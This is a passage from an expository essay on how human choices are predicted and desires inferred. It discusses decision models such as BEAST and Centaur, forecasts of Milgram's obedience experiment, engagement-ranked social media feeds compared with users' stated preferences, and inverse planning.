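- To have the best chance of winning anything, she should take the 3 points.
- If she treats all outcomes as equally likely, the ticket is worth 2 points, so she should take the 3 points.

Three of the four favour the certain points, and the ticket's advantage in expected value is only 0.2. BEAST still attributes to Anna a desire for money and a dislike of regret, but its accuracy comes from describing how she acts on them. On the simplest problems, which prospect theory was designed for, Plonsky and colleagues found that BEAST predicted choices as accurately as the average choice of 15 people, while prospect theory matched the average of only 7.

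In *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations*, Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan (2026) draw a more radical conclusion from these competitions. Prospect theory assumes that people believe the stated odds and work out what each gamble is worth to them. In Erev's view, people doubt the description, recall similar situations and do what worked best then. Erev helped create BEAST, so he has a stake in this. If he is right, predicting Anna's choices depends less on knowing her taste for risk than on knowing which choices have worked out well for her before. A predictor would still need to know what she counts as working out well.

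Theory can also substitute directly for missing data. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) describes networks trained on choices generated by BEAST before any human ones.

Theory may still improve predictions when there are many records, although BEAST itself predicted less well than the unconstrained network on Peterson and colleagues' large dataset. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025), the final version of the competition study, reports that a hybrid of BEAST and machine learning predicts better than neural networks trained on extensive data. The hybrid also predicts well in experiments unlike the ones it learned from.

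This advantage may depend on gambles being described in numbers. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025), which Plonsky co-wrote, studied gambles described in words. Language models trained on people's choices did better without the theory, even though the researchers tried three ways of adding BEAST. BEAST needs numerical payoffs and probabilities, which a phrase such as "a small chance of a large prize" doesn't provide.

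### One language model for 160 experiments

All of these models predict one kind of choice. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to predict many kinds with a single model, Centaur. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and trained it further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, containing more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They trained it to predict only the participants' responses, not the instructions.

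The first test used people whose data the researchers had held back. Binz and colleagues measured error with the same logarithm used for the mouse and the cheese, but reversed the sign, so lower is better. Centaur's average error was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for each task. This is equivalent to giving people's actual responses a probability of 64 percent instead of 57. Centaur beat the specialised models in every experiment but one.

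The other tests changed the task. In one experiment from the training data, participants choose a spaceship, land on a planet and ask an alien for treasure. Centaur also predicted people well in a version with magic carpets, with an error of 0.51 against 0.61 for the specialised model. This change is modest because the game's structure stays the same. A harder test added a third option to a game that had two in the training data. Centaur's error was 0.42, while the specialised model's was 0.98, hardly better than the 1.10 that guessing among three options would give. On questions about logical reasoning, a subject the researchers deliberately left out of the training data, Centaur's error was 1.65 and the original Llama's was 1.92.

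In *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*, O'Grady (2025) reported for Science that many cognitive scientists were unimpressed. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, call Centaur a step towards a "model of behavior sans cognition". They argue that a theory of the mind must rule some things out. No serious theory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, but Centaur could learn to predict people whose memories worked that way if the data included such people. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, value the collection of experiments but object to treating the model as a contribution to a theory of cognition.

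Another complaint from Orr and colleagues, that Centaur has 7,000 times as many parameters as there are choices in the data, overstates the problem. The further training left Llama's own parameters unchanged and added only 0.15 percent as many new ones, or roughly ten for every choice. Ten is still a lot, but a model that had merely memorised its data would not do well on new people and new tasks.

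Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, gave other language models a description of the spaceship task without training them on it, and some predicted people about as well as Centaur did. They warn against the "ascription fallacy" of crediting a program with human mental processes because its output matches human behaviour. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026), in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality*, argue that Centaur has only ever done one task, which is to continue a story about a person in an experiment, whether that person is playing a slot machine or remembering letters.

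Binz and colleagues leave it to future research to turn Centaur into a unified theory of cognition. They also recall that when others first proposed a unified model of cognition, researchers worried that established fields would attack it, and they offer Centaur's performance against the specialised models as an answer.

The critics have a good case against Centaur as a model of the mind, but a much weaker one against it as a predictor. Like Centaur, Dennett's Earthling predicted what people would do without taking part himself. He overheard the beginning of a story about some people and a dinner, and worked out how it would continue.

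Researchers also use such networks to improve theories. Binz and colleagues studied an experiment in which people chose between two products that several experts had rated. Another language model proposed that people pick the product with more good ratings and break ties by following the most reliable expert. Centaur predicted the choices much better than this rule, so the researchers examined the cases that only Centaur got right and found that people had followed a reliable expert against the majority. They then blended the two parts of the rule. The new rule was as accurate as Centaur, and a person could still read it.

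Newer models are designed from the start to be interpretable. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) put neural networks inside an interpretable model of how people learn from rewards. They question the usual assumption that a few running summaries of past rewards drive people's choices. In *Tiny AI Models Reveal How We Really Make Decisions*, Devitt describes networks small enough for researchers to work out the strategy each one has learned.

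### Whether the network has learned desires without labels

Peterson and colleagues' unconstrained network has no utility function, but its designers still relied on a desire when they chose its inputs. They included payoffs and probabilities, but not the colour of the buttons or the day of the week, because they knew that people want money. Training a network to identify which of a thousand features mattered would have required far more data.

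Peterson and colleagues also found some evidence about what the network learned. Its internal activity grouped the problems in much the same way as their mixture of theories did. For example, the problems on which the mixture used its loss-averse curve clustered together. This does not prove that the network contains a utility curve, since, as *Formalising the intentional stance 1* proved, one can attribute suitable beliefs and a goal to anything after the fact. But the mixture also predicts choices on new problems nearly as accurately as the network and learns from fewer examples, which is a practical advantage of the kind Dennett claimed for attributing desires.

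The two approaches make different predictions when people's goals change. Suppose an experimenter told participants to finish with as few points as possible. Someone who had been predicting their choices by attributing to them a desire for points would replace that desire with its opposite and keep everything else. The unconstrained network has no input for people's goals, so it would keep predicting that they choose the better gamble until someone retrained it. It has learned what people choose when they want money, and that desire is not a separate part of the network that anyone can change.

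Centaur might do better, because its transcripts include the instructions. For example, before one slot-machine game, the instructions tell participants to choose the machines that "will give you the most points". So Centaur, like Dennett's waiter after taking an order, often does not have to infer what people want. It is less clear whether Centaur uses this information. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition* (2025) argues that the model falls short in understanding instructions. If so, Centaur may also be relying on what people usually do in such games.

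For ordinary gambles, a predictor doesn't need an explicit theory of desire if it has thousands of examples and someone has already chosen the right inputs. With only a few hundred examples, it does better with a theory. Most of these forecasts concern averages. When Peterson and colleagues adapted their mixture to individuals, its error was only slightly lower than prospect theory's, at 0.058 against 0.063.

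The desires involved are shallow. Wanting a slightly larger bonus this afternoon is momentary, although it rests on a stable preference for having more money. A dislike of losses would be a second stable preference if it held across problems, but in the mixture it depends on the alternatives. None of the gambling models represents whether people approve of their own caution. Centaur came closest to reflective values when Binz and colleagues tested it on the Moral Machine experiment, which asks people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Centaur predicted those answers well, but the participants were judging an imaginary crash and risked nothing by giving the answer they approved of.

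## Milgram's forecasters and the values they wrongly relied on

The Moral Machine experiment only asked people whom a car should spare. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran a study at Yale in which people had to act on their moral views, and he asked others to predict the result. The forecasters expected almost everyone to refuse to hurt a stranger, and they were badly wrong.

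### The experiment and the forecasts

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes the first published version of the experiment. Milgram recruited 40 men from around New Haven, including postal clerks, teachers and labourers, for what he told them was a study of memory. Each recruit drew lots with a man who seemed to be another volunteer to decide who would teach and who would learn. Milgram had rigged the draw so that the recruit always became the teacher. The other man was an accountant whom Milgram had trained to play the learner.

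The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist. The teacher sat at a machine with thirty switches, from 15 volts to 450, and had to move up one switch each time the learner gave a wrong answer. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 and then fell silent. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four replies, beginning with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on." The experimenter could not punish a teacher who left, and the teacher would keep his $4.50 either way.

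The shocks were fake, but nearly all the teachers thought they were real. On average, they rated the pain of the last few shocks at 13.4 on a 14-point scale.

Milgram gave fourteen Yale seniors studying psychology a detailed description of the experiment and asked them how 100 Americans would behave. In *The Perils of Obedience*, he reports forecasts from several other groups, who considered a version in which the learner demands to be released at 150 volts.

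| Forecasters | What they expected |
|---|---|
| Yale psychology seniors | On average, 1.2 percent would give the highest shock; the highest guess was 3 percent |
| Milgram's colleagues, asked informally | Few if any would go beyond "Very Strong Shock", a label that ended at 240 volts |
| Psychiatrists | Most would go no further than 150 volts, 4 percent would reach 300, and about one in a thousand would reach 450 |
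| College sophomores, middle-class adults, graduate students and faculty | Virtually everyone would refuse to obey |

All 40 men went to at least 300 volts, and 26 (65 percent) went to 450. In the version with the spoken demand, 25 of 40 went to 450. According to the Open University, members of the public expected people to stop at around 140 volts on average, but the actual average was 368.

Milgram did not report the students' reasons. The most natural explanation is that they assumed people have a stable objection to hurting others and would act on it. Milgram suggested that the students might have done better if they had been closer to the situation, since a written description leaves out a lot. But people who watched through one-way mirrors and knew every detail also underestimated how far the men would go.

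The forecasters were probably right about what the men valued. Many of the men sweated, trembled and dug their fingernails into their skin. Some called the experiment senseless but continued. One businessman pushed his fist into his forehead and muttered "Oh God, let's stop it", but obeyed to the end. Milgram concluded that the men were often acting against their own values.

### Predicting from roles, situations and habits

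Someone who ignored values might have made a better forecast. Milgram also ran the experiment on 43 unpaid Yale undergraduates, with very similar results, so anyone who copied the figure from the first group would have been close. Anna's flatmate could use the same method if he had a record of a thousand evenings with biscuits. The method has limits, because obedience varied enormously across the 23 versions of the experiment that Milgram eventually ran.

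Andrews (2012), in *Do Apes Read Minds?*, argues that people make most everyday predictions without attributing beliefs or desires. When she asks a bank teller for $100, she expects to get it because tellers normally hand over the money and it is their job to do so, and she expects the same of a cash machine for the same reasons. People also predict from stereotypes, personality traits, what someone did last time and what they themselves would do.

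In one experiment that Andrews describes, people had to predict how many hours a college runner would train in the coming week. They could first learn either how long he had trained the week before or how hard-working his best friend thought he was. They were significantly more likely to ask how long he had trained.

Andrews also reinterprets Dennett's telephone call about dinner. People generally do what they say they will, so one can predict from the caller's promise that the caller will bring a bottle of wine. One might object that understanding a promise requires attributing a state of mind to the speaker. Andrews replies that a child under three expects her father to chase her when he says he will, although children that age do not yet understand that beliefs can be false.

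This reply works better for beliefs than for desires. Andrews accepts that young children recognise other people's intentions and emotions. The book opens with a girl of two and a half who explains that another child is crying "because she wants her mommy". The girl is explaining behaviour, not predicting it, but she evidently has some idea of what it is to want something.

Andrews also argues that knowing someone's beliefs and desires is often not enough to predict what they will do. Suppose Mary cannot stand Fred and believes he will be at the faculty meeting. She may stay away, or she may attend because her tenure review is coming up. Andrews would rather know whether Mary has said she will come. Thinking about reasons can even make predictions worse. In a study by Wilson and LaFleur, students predicted whether they would be friendly towards another student. Those who first considered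 their reasons became more confident in their predictions but were less accurate.

If Andrews is right, Milgram's forecasters may not have been thinking about the participants' values. Researchers at Stanford asked students to walk around campus wearing a board that read "Repent!" Students who agreed thought that more than half of other students would agree, while those who refused thought fewer than a quarter would. A forecaster who imagined himself refusing to shock the learner could likewise have expected everyone else to refuse, without attributing any particular desire to them.

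There is also evidence that habits predict some actions better than intentions do. *Habits* (Neal, Wood and Quinn, 2006) reports that in diary studies, much of everyday action was habitual repetition, which familiar surroundings can trigger without any intention. *Habit and Intention in Everyday Life* (Ouellette and Wood, 1998) combined 64 studies. Most had asked people how often they had done something and whether they intended to do it, and some had then recorded what people did next. Overall, intentions predicted later behaviour better than past behaviour did, with a correlation of 0.54 compared with 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

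The result was different for routine acts. Ouellette and Wood calculated how much weight a forecaster should give to each predictor while holding the other fixed.

| Kind of act | Weight on past behaviour | Weight on intention |
|---|---|---|
| Done daily or weekly in stable settings, such as wearing a seat belt or going to class | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Done once or twice a year in changing settings, such as giving blood or getting a flu shot | 0.12 | 0.62 |

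These weights come from only eight sets of results for the frequent acts and six for the rare ones, and the results varied considerably within each group. In later work on health behaviour, Hagger, Polet and Lintunen added past behaviour to a model that predicts actions from intentions. Leaving out past behaviour can make intentions look more predictive than they are.

However, people's past acts are related to what they want. For the frequent acts, past behaviour and intention correlated at 0.70. Ouellette and Wood also think that habitual acts can serve a person's goals even when the person no longer thinks about them. A driver who puts on a seat belt every morning probably still wants to survive a crash. A forecaster can predict that the driver will wear the seat belt without mentioning that desire, but this doesn't show that the driver lacks it.

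Unlike a morning drive, giving electric shocks was not a habit for any of the men in Milgram's laboratory, so one would expect their intentions to matter more. But the studies that Ouellette and Wood combined had asked people whether they intended to do the specific act being predicted, whereas Milgram's forecasters had only a general idea of what people value. Nobody had told them of a specific intention, such as to stop if the learner pounded on the wall.

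Andrews concedes that predictors may need to attribute beliefs and desires to people in strange situations, where no script, stereotype or past behaviour applies. Milgram's experiment was such a situation for most people, unless they saw it as an ordinary case of volunteers following a scientist's instructions. A forecaster who relied on the volunteer's role would have expected more obedience, but would not have known whether it would last to 200 volts or to 450.

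### Did the forecasters attribute the wrong desires?

A defender of Dennett can reply that the forecasters' mistake was to attribute the wrong desires, or too few. If someone wrongly expects Anna to take a biscuit because he doesn't know she is saving her appetite for dinner, he should correct his account of what she wants, but he has no reason to stop attributing desires to her.

Milgram's own explanation fits this reply. He thought the men were torn between two deeply ingrained dispositions, one not to harm people and the other to obey legitimate authorities. They had volunteered to help, accepted payment and seen the learner volunteer too, so they might also have felt they owed the experimenter their cooperation.

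Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity*, argue that people in such studies may identify with authorities who present vicious acts as virtuous, and reject the idea that participants conform blindly. Reicher, Haslam and Smith, in *Working Toward the Experimenter*, apply this to Milgram's participants and call it "identification-based followership". On this view, the men who continued giving shocks did so partly because they valued the research and saw themselves as helping the experimenter with it.

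Some of the evidence comes from Milgram's archive at Yale. In *'Happy to have been of service'*, Haslam, Reicher and colleagues studied how participants reacted to having taken part. They argue that the participants' happiness is what most needs explaining, and one would expect it if the participants believed in the research. But Milgram's staff had by then introduced them to the unharmed learner and tried to put them at ease, so their happiness may reflect how the experiment ended more than why they kept pressing the switches.

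Interviews that Milgram's team held straight after the experiment are harder for this account to explain. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz found that relatively few participants in these interviews said they had continued out of commitment to the experimenter or to science. Participants said instead that they had trusted the experimenter not to let them do serious harm. Haslam and Reicher, in *A truth that does not always speak its name*, reply that this is consistent with their view. It could be, since someone who identifies with a scientist's work is likely to trust the scientist. Hollander and Turowetz responded in *Multiple compliant processes* (2018). As the title suggests, they think people complied in more than one way.

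If the participants trusted the experimenter, the forecasters might have been right about the men's desires but wrong about their beliefs. The experimenter told the men that the shocks could be extremely painful but would cause no permanent tissue damage. A man who believed this could care about the learner's safety and still keep giving shocks, though he would have to set aside the learner's pain. The same behaviour fits several combinations of belief and desire, as in Dennett's example of the man under the tree.

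These explanations all came after the result. Since one can always find beliefs and desires to fit what someone has already done, the reply is convincing only if the new attributions improve predictions of other versions of the experiment. For example, if participants obeyed because they believed in the research, fewer should obey when its purpose seems trivial, even if the experimenter is just as commanding. Milgram reported that moving the study away from Yale affected the results, but the move could have made both the research and the experimenter seem less respectable.

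### Traits and the desires below them

Andrews treats traits as an alternative to beliefs and desires. If we know that an aunt is stingy and a colleague is generous, we can predict who will give the better wedding present without considering what either of them wants. Westra, in *Character and theory of mind*, argues that the two methods belong to a single system with several levels. Character traits are at the top because they are stable. They help a predictor guess the faster-changing beliefs and desires below them, which the predictor then uses to forecast behaviour. When the forecast fails, the predictor can revise the levels above.

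On this account, we think the generous colleague will probably want to please the couple, so we expect a good present. In *Stereotypes, Theory of Mind, and the Action-Prediction Hierarchy*, Westra adds stereotypes to the system. They affect predictions mainly by suggesting traits, as when someone hears that a man is training for the priesthood and assumes he is kind.

Andrews has evidence that people can use such labels without thinking about desires. Therapists teach some autistic children to call a smiling person "happy" and to expect a happy person to laugh or hug. The children can then make these predictions even if they have trouble attributing mental states. But this shows only that such predictions are possible without attributing desires. Adults who can attribute desires may still do so when they predict from a trait, as Westra proposes.

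Westra's account also helps explain how Milgram's forecasters could have gone wrong. They might have inferred that a kind man would want to spare the learner and would therefore refuse. But many of the men were presumably cooperative as well as kind, and a cooperative man would want to do what the experimenter asked. The forecasters could have attributed both traits correctly and still not known which desire the men would act on.

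### How much a value counts

A predictor can attribute a value to someone without knowing how strongly it will affect what they do in a given situation. A utility function for one of Milgram's subjects would need a number for how much he wanted to spare the learner and another for how much he wanted to cooperate. If we know only that he thinks it is wrong to hurt people, we know that sparing the learner counts in favour of stopping, but not how much.

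The objection to hurting people was probably a reflective value for many of the men, since they condemned what they were doing while they did it. It also seems to have stopped some of them. One of the fourteen who refused to go on said, "I'm sorry I can't do that to a man". Nine of the fourteen quit after the shocks at 300 or 315 volts, when the learner pounded on the wall. Nobody who went beyond 375 volts quit. Perhaps the men found it easier to continue once the learner was silent, or those who cared most about him had already left.

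Small changes in a situation can also alter how much a value affects behaviour. Andrews describes an experiment at Princeton in which theology students were less likely to help a person in need when they were running late. Being late presumably did not change their opinion of helping people, so a forecaster who knew their values would also have needed to know how late they were.

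## Recommender systems and the next click

Milgram's forecasters thought about what people valued and were badly wrong about what those people would do. Social media companies instead predict what each user will click on from what that user and others have clicked on before, and they mostly ignore whether the user would approve of the click. A program that uses such predictions to choose what to show someone is called a *recommender system*.

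### How a feed ranks posts

According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, people on Twitter, now X, write about 400 million posts a day, and each user reads only a few hundred. The platform removes illegal posts, selects some of the rest and ranks them. It earns money from advertising, so it wants to keep users entertained, but that aim doesn't determine which of two posts to rank higher. Most platforms therefore rank posts by predicted *engagement*, meaning behavior they can measure, such as likes, replies and time spent watching.

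In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, report. They included replying, retweeting and lingering for at least two minutes. A simple way to combine such predictions is to multiply each probability by a weight and add up the results:

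score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

The weights can decide the order. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, according to Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. Suppose Anna has a 10 percent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1 percent chance of replying to it. For a stranger's rant about cyclists, the chances are 2 percent and 4 percent. If a like counts 1 and a reply counts 27, the scores are:

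photo: 1 × 0.10 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.37

rant: 1 × 0.02 + 27 × 0.04 = 1.10

The rant goes first. If likes and replies counted equally, the photo would win by 0.11 to 0.06.

This formula has no term for what Anna wants. The company attributes a desire to her when it treats her engagement as a sign that she wanted to see the post. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour *revealed preferences*, and those people report when asked *stated preferences*.

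The method works by its own standard, which is engagement. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned active US users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement.

A system that predicts clicks can also learn lasting tastes, because they help it predict the next click. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that encouraged users to sleep by promoting videos between 1 and 5 a.m. in which celebrities told viewers to get some rest. Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent among users randomly assigned to the campaign, and their engagement stayed higher for weeks after it ended. Luo and colleagues think the system had been showing some of these users too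 few celebrity videos, and learned to show them more when they watched the reminders. On this account, the system had found a stable preference, but clicks would not have revealed a viewer's wish to be asleep by two.

### The smart pantry

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) illustrates what this approach can miss with an imaginary *smart pantry*, which observes what you eat and orders more of it. It never lets you run out of milk, and it sends samples of new foods that you turn out to like. But you eat Doritos whenever they are in front of you, so you have resolved to keep only a few small bags in the house. The pantry gradually replaces the small bags with large ones and then orders more of those, and you end up eating far more than you want to.

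The contents of your pantry may predict what you eat very well, but it would be a mistake to infer from empty Doritos bags that you want more Doritos in the house. Kleinberg and colleagues call this an *inversion problem* because the goal involves a mental state that behavioural data do not measure directly, so someone has to work backwards from the behaviour to the state.

They compare this to sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long a sound takes to come back, and the crew need physics to turn that delay into a distance. The pantry's designers would similarly need psychology to infer what people want from what they eat, including some account of why people eat things they would rather not have bought. More records of what people eat would improve the pantry's forecasts of what they will eat, but wouldn't supply that account.

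Your shopping gave some evidence of the deal before the pantry arrived. You kept buying small bags even though you finished every one, which is odd if you just want as many Doritos as possible. A system that records only what you eat can't use this evidence, and you stop producing any once the system does the shopping.

Inversion problems can involve beliefs as well as desires. Developers often train programs to read X-rays by having them predict what a radiologist would say. Radiologists may make up to 25 percent more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. A hospital wants their considered judgement, but a program that predicted them perfectly would also reproduce the errors they make when tired.

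Kleinberg and colleagues define a person's preferences as what the person would choose if they chose more deliberately. They concede that nobody can hope to measure true preferences, and there is a mathematical proof that even predicting a person's every action would not be enough to tell what they want. Researchers can still ask people what they want and compare the answers with what the algorithm shows them.

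### What Facebook users said they wanted

*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison for two Facebook systems. News Feed ranks posts by a user's friends and learns from how people react as they scroll. People You May Know suggests new friends and learns from whom people decide to add. In a survey of 300 users, people reported thinking harder about adding a friend than about reacting to a post. Agan and colleagues expected more prejudice in snap reactions, and therefore in News Feed.

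The researchers interviewed 662 American Facebook users over video calls with screen sharing. For each of the first 60 posts in a user's feed, an interviewer noted the poster's apparent race, and the user rated from 1 to 7 how much they wanted to see the post. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, News Feed ranked those by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher on average. The researchers found no such difference in the friend suggestions of 436 users, and they could rule out one larger than about 0.19 places.

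A comparison of Hindu and Muslim users in India gave similar results. News Feed ranked posts by friends of the user's own religion 1.11 places higher than posts by friends of the other religion. For friend suggestions, the measured difference was about a fifth of a place, but with only 200 participants, the true difference could be considerably larger.

The users' own ratings showed hardly any preference for their own group. For 104 of the Americans, Agan and colleagues also recorded the last ten posts each had reacted to:

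| Ten posts per user | Share by people of the user's own race |
|---|---|
| Those the user rated highest | 44.7% |
| Those News Feed ranked first | 50.5% |
| Those the user had most recently reacted to | 59.9% |

The feed's ranking fell between what people said they wanted and what they did. Users might have hidden a prejudice when rating the posts, but when the researchers asked 50 of them what the study was about, none mentioned race.

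It is less certain that quick, automatic behaviour caused the bias. Agan and colleagues acknowledge that the two systems differ in other ways. They also asked users how familiar each suggested friend was, rather than whether they wanted to add that person.

More direct evidence comes from a laboratory experiment in which 981 people chose films recommended by strangers whose names suggested their race and gender. People who had to hurry were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if someone from their own group had recommended it, compared with 1.4 points for people with plenty of time. But in a second experiment, with 753 white men, neither preference was statistically significant.

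### The Twitter audit

Milli and colleagues compared engagement with stated preferences on Twitter. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Milli and colleagues found that people rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than the latest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, a unit based on how much ratings normally vary. Among political tweets, people rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 lower. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or the reader's own side, by 0.24.

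So engagement was some guide to what people wanted, but a worse one for politics, where people often react to things they dislike. The researchers also simulated a feed from the ten tweets each user had rated highest. Its tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in the algorithm's feed, mostly because fewer came from the other political side, but they were no less hostile towards that side.

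This complicates the Facebook result, where people's considered answers favoured their own group less than their reactions did. On Twitter, asking people what they wanted may have strengthened the preference for their own political side. Milli and colleagues suggest that this preference may be partly deliberate. People sometimes endorse their biases, so a system that learned their reflective values would learn those biases too.

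Epstein and colleagues came closer to measuring such values. They asked 715 American users of X about 19 basic values, including caring, tradition and obedience to rules, and used a language model to identify the same values in posts. People's stated values correlated with those in posts from accounts they followed, at 0.30 on average. Their correlation with the values that X's algorithm amplified was −0.15, so the algorithm tended to promote posts that went against what people said they valued. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a second study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

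Replies may explain part of this. The posts that people liked or reposted generally fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. These figures come from only 149 people, but they suggest how a system could predict behaviour correctly and still misunderstand it. If Anna cares about refugees and argues with a post that insults them, her reply expresses a value she would endorse. A system that correctly predicted her reply would be wrong to conclude that she wants more posts like that one.

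### Ranking by what people ask for

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults curated their own news feeds. These feeds had less in common with an engagement-maximising feed than randomly ordered feeds did. This gap is bigger than the one Milli and colleagues found for tweets in general, but it fits their result for political tweets.

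How people are asked what they want from a feed matters. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), some participants got a feed based on an interview about what they wanted to see. They preferred it to a baseline feed 48 percent of the time and preferred the baseline 29 percent of the time. Participants who instead used a structured manual method showed no clear preference for the feed it produced. Many people may not have a ready answer when asked what they want.

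Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tested a browser extension for YouTube Shorts. Users could write down what they wanted to see more or less of, and the extension occasionally asked them questions as they scrolled. It then steered YouTube's algorithm by simulating viewing behaviour, and it added and removed videos itself. Over the ten-day study, an average of 49.3 percent of the videos in these users' feeds matched what they had asked to see more of, compared with 20.3 percent for users of a version that left them to take the initiative. Only 15 people took part, so Barua and colleagues call their results suggestive. They also did not compare the extension with an ordinary feed.

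Most of these people's requests were not very deep. They wanted *Malcolm in the Middle*, New York restaurants or the history of the Beatles, and they rarely mentioned how much time they spent watching or whether it had become compulsive. Their requests revealed mainly stable preferences and few of the reflective values the designers had hoped to encourage.

A much larger field experiment with 9,386 people, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), tested five new ways of ranking posts. Four were meant to reduce political polarisation and the fifth to teach people more about the news, but none ranked posts by stated preference.

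### Ninety-nine boring days

A system may never learn people's deeper wants, even though modeling them correctly could make its predictions more accurate. To explain why, the AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks will be right on 99 days out of 100. A model that includes the goal could be right every day, but small errors about how the person pursues it could bring its accuracy below 99 percent.

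Log loss, the measure used for Centaur, shows how close this contest can be. Each day a model loses −ln *p* points, where *p* is the probability it gave to what the person did, so a lower total is better. Suppose the first model is 99 percent sure every day that the person will do something boring. It loses about 0.01 on each of the first 99 days and 4.61 on the last:

enjoys boring work: 99 × 0.01005 + 4.605 = 5.60

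The second model expects the right action every day, including day 100, but is less sure of it. It may not know, for instance, whether the person will think there is time for a day off. Its total depends on how confident it is:

works for the goal, 93 percent sure: 100 × 0.0726 = 7.26

works for the goal, 95 percent sure: 100 × 0.0513 = 5.13

The correct account of what the person wants scores worse than the wrong one when it assigns 93 percent probability to its prediction each day. It scores better only if that probability is above about 94.6 percent.

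Steinhardt and Evans consider the reply that understanding a student's goal could also help predict the details, such as which chapters the student will read before an exam. That may be true, but they point to next-word prediction, where a similar hope failed. Linguists had good reason to think that sentences have a tree-like structure, yet programs that used this structure did worse than programs that treated language as a simple sequence.

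The wrong model does badly when the situation changes. Suppose a shortcut to the goal appears on day 50 and the person takes it. The model that attributes enjoyment of boring work to them predicts that they will carry on, and its total loss is 5.10. The model that gives each of its predictions a probability of 93 percent has a total loss of only 3.63. With these numbers, the second model has the lower total loss whenever the shortcut appears by day 73. After that, its small daily losses outweigh the benefit of predicting the shortcut correctly.

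More generally, a model can predict what we observe and still be wrong about the causes we do not observe. Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, gives the example of a model that uses people's drink purchases to infer what they want but has no information about the weather. If a shop advertised more in hot weeks, the model might infer that advertisements make people want cold drinks. Its forecasts would be good until the shop advertised in a cold week. Steinhardt proposes judging such a model by its predictions across many different situations, including ones that have not happened. Dennett's mouse faced a test of this kind when someone moved the bar.

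### Predicting who will leave

Companies also have a commercial reason to look beyond the next click. The maker of the smart pantry wants you to enjoy it long enough to buy another or recommend it to a friend. The number of Doritos you ate would mislead the company if it were predicting whether you would still want the pantry in a year, because that number would rise as you became less happy with the purchase. Your preference for keeping only a few small bags would be a much better predictor.

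Some platforms already do a little of this. Milli and colleagues note that platforms test ranking algorithms partly by whether users keep coming back. At a workshop, 18 experts from seven major platforms agreed that many companies predict how users would answer survey questions about a post and use those predictions in ranking, and that doing so can improve retention. Other researchers have designed a recommender that models when people return to a platform, as a sign of whether the platform gave them something they value on reflection. But Milli and colleagues judge that platforms still make little use of stated preferences and rank mainly by engagement.

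A company could try to predict cancellations without considering preferences. With records of enough customers, it might notice that households whose snack orders triple tend to return the pantry. However, each customer chooses thousands of snacks and cancels at most once, so the company would have far less data on cancellations than on snack choices. A theory of what people want helped most in predicting choices between gambles when data were scarce, and it could help here for the same reason.

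The need to represent stable preferences therefore depends on how far ahead the company has to predict, and a long record alone does not create it. The model that represented someone as enjoying boring work had a hundred days of data, but it could score best because every day counted equally. It would have scored worse than its rival if its only task had been to predict on day 1 what the person would do on day 100. Similarly, a system that predicts the next click can do well by representing momentary wants and a few lasting tastes, while one that predicts next year's cancellations benefits more from representing stable preferences.

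Even a year-long forecast may not capture what people value on reflection. Some people regret the hours they spend on an app but keep using it. A company that predicts only who will leave can count them as satisfied customers and still predict correctly.

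## The student who puts off a paper

Platforms that rank posts by engagement treat what people do as a sign of what they want. This assumption can be badly wrong about a student who has nine days to write a paper and spends the first six watching films. The student may not care about the paper, but plenty of people leave work they care a great deal about until the last night. To tell students who don't care from those who do, a predictor needs some account of how wants turn into actions.

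### Working backwards from actions to wants

*Inverse planning* starts with a person's actions and looks for goals that would have made those actions sensible. It reverses ordinary planning, which starts with a goal, such as getting home, and looks for the actions that would achieve it with the least effort. A closely related method, *inverse reinforcement learning*, searches for the utility function (which AI researchers call a reward function) that best accounts for what an agent does.

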